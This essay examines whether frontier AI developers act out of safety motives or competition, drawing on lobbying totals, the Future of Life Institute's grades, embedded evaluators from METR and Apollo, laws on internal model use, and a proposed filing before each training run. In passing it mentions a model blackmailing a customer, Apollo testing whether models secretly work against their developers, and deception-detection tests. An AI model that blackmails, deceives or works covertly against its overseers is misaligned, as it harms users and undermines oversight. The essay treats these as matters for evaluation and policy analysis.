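American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which issues they lobby on, but not which side they take, so the totals don't show whether a company sought regulation or resisted it. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024 and Anthropic $720,000. Those figures are old, but newer ones would have the same limitation. A company's position on a particular bill is more informative. Experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute found that the public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation.

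### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and its survey, up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas on the American school scale, from A (best) to F (fail). Each company's overall grade is an average across the areas.

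| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | No |

Existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling very powerful systems, was every company's weakest area shown here, or tied for weakest. The gap is wide for the three leaders. They tell the public a fair amount about their systems, but the experts were not convinced that they could control much stronger ones.

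The Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also admits that it has difficulty distinguishing companies that do little from those that disclose little. One indicator in its index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, but a developer that sincerely believed the frontier argument might well refuse to sign. The index is useful for finding out which companies have safeguards and which have barely started, but a company motivated by competition could also earn a C+ if its customers were worried about safety and it had good lawyers.

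### Why publishing safety research can be good business

Profit alone could lead a developer to publish its safety research and keep its capability research secret, according to an argument from an AI safety forum. The same pattern can make the developer look as if it cares about everyone's safety.

Anthropic has a selfish reason to share safety methods and hide capability methods, because it gains when OpenAI's models behave well and loses when they become more capable. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can easily show that Claude can, and the customer switches. But if ChatGPT blackmails a customer, the customer may give up on AI altogether, since such failures are rare and Anthropic can't easily show that Claude is safer. By the same reasoning, we should expect every company to spend too little on safety, since much of the benefit goes to its competitors.

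The person who proposed this model was not confident in it, and another user objected that customers can easily compare some safety work. Customers can see when one model refuses a harmless request that another answers, so a company that has learned to avoid needless refusals would want to keep its method secret. This objection seems right, so the argument applies only to safety work that customers rarely notice, which includes work on the catastrophic risks that developers say they worry about most.

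Anthropic publishes a great deal of safety research, but in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* it earned a point on only 3 of the first 18 questions, which concern training data. It repeatedly said that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages". It even withheld its purpose for generating artificial training data. A safety-motivated developer might also hide this information to avoid speeding up its rivals, so the secrecy isn't evidence against a safety motive. Anthropic's safety papers are also only weak evidence of such a motive, unless publishing them put it at a disadvantage.

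### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders would learn more if they could see the records directly. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators, and both have since begun to do so.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six researchers from METR laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio,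 for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Bank examiners also work for the state, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators and pays one of them, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

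OpenAI's programme began less smoothly. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will have trouble learning anything the company hasn't decided to tell them.

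On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to check, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

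That restriction matters a great deal for judging motive. Evaluators can learn from data and code what a model was trained to do, but they are more likely to learn why by talking to the people who argued about it. In any case, both companies have asked their evaluators mainly about risk. An evaluator with an employee's access could ask how often managers turned down the safety team's requests for chips, and what they used the chips for instead. The answers would have done much to settle the dispute over OpenAI's 20 percent.

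Anthropic considers information about its computing power and training too commercially sensitive to make public, so METR may learn how the company divides its chips but not be free to publish what it learns.

### What the law requires

Companies often use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all address the risks of this internal use. The American laws require regular reports, by default every three months, but set no minimum standard for the safety plan a company has to follow. The European code covers only the companies that sign it and applies less clearly to internal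 use.

These rules are about risk, and when Delaney and colleagues organise their model report around "means, motive, and opportunity", they mean the motive of a misbehaving AI system or a rogue employee rather than the developer. The reports could still provide a useful clue to a developer's priorities. Signatories of the European code must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including in developing other models. If a developer says it built a model for safety research, the AI Office could see whether it used the model for that or immediately used it to develop a successor.

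Developers might never publish the details. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how the company's staff used its models and internal monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. METR had seen some of this evidence, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Outside testing can also finish late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many teams inside the company had begun using its model before outside testers finished their work.

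Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. If auditors check whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, they will learn about its risk controls and perhaps the content of some of its research, but a company can follow its plan perfectly while training the model for revenue. What the audits reveal will depend largely on how much auditors can inspect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance for such audits (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

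Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models without being invited, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers are meant to enforce the law and investigate serious risks, and providers don't have to justify training a model. But a demand for documents could turn up planning papers, as a lawsuit can, and those might show why managers chose a certain model size or release date. The public would probably not see them, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

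The White House accord of 29 September is the weakest of these arrangements. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary and concerns safety practices, so it covers only risk. It has had at least one result, since OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. As Mowshowitz points out, this also let OpenAI measure itself against a weaker promise than the one Altman had made earlier the same month.

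### A filing before each training run

None of these rules requires a developer to say in advance why it needs a particular model. A simple filing could fill that gap. Before a large training run, the developer would give an auditor a dated statement of:

- the safety question that the model is meant to answer
- the least capable model that would be enough to answer it, with evidence that existing models are not
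- the result that would make the developer stop.

Suppose a developer has a method for detecting deception that works on its current models, and wants to know whether it still works on a larger one. The developer states in a filing that a training run of 10^26 operations would be enough to find out, and that it will stop building larger models if the method misses more than 5 percent of the deceptions researchers have planted. A year later, an auditor finds that the run used 4 × 10^26 operations. By the developer's own estimate, answering the safety question required only a quarter of that computing power. The auditor would also check whether researchers ran the deception test before the developer released the model and, if the method failed, whether the developer stopped building larger models.

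The filing lets an auditor answer part of the counterfactual question by measuring the difference between the model the developer said safety required and the one it built. An honest developer with mixed motives could file that safety requires only the smaller run and that it is paying for the larger one to attract customers. That admission would be valuable because it goes against the company's interest.

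A competitive developer could still pass. It would choose the most profitable model size first and then look for a safety question that needs a model that large. This would be easy because any new frontier model might have dangers that smaller models lack. The developer could name a very unlikely result as its condition for stopping, assign a few researchers to the study, and publish their findings. Every statement in its filing would be true and the auditor would find nothing wrong, but the developer would have trained the same model on the same schedule even if it had no interest in safety.

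The auditor could make this harder by showing the safety question to outside researchers, who might be able to answer it with an open-weight model. They could also propose the stopping result. But a developer would need to reveal some of its plans to them, and could reasonably object that rivals might learn from the answers. A sincere developer might also fail the test, because researchers can't always predict how large a model they will need.

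A series of filings would be more informative than a single one. Suppose that only half of safety questions require a model as large as customers want, and that each training run is independent. A developer that trained only the models its safety research required would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 percent, of matching the size customers want five times in a row, while a competitive developer would match it every time. Five matches would therefore be strong evidence of competition, even if the auditor found each filing convincing on its own.
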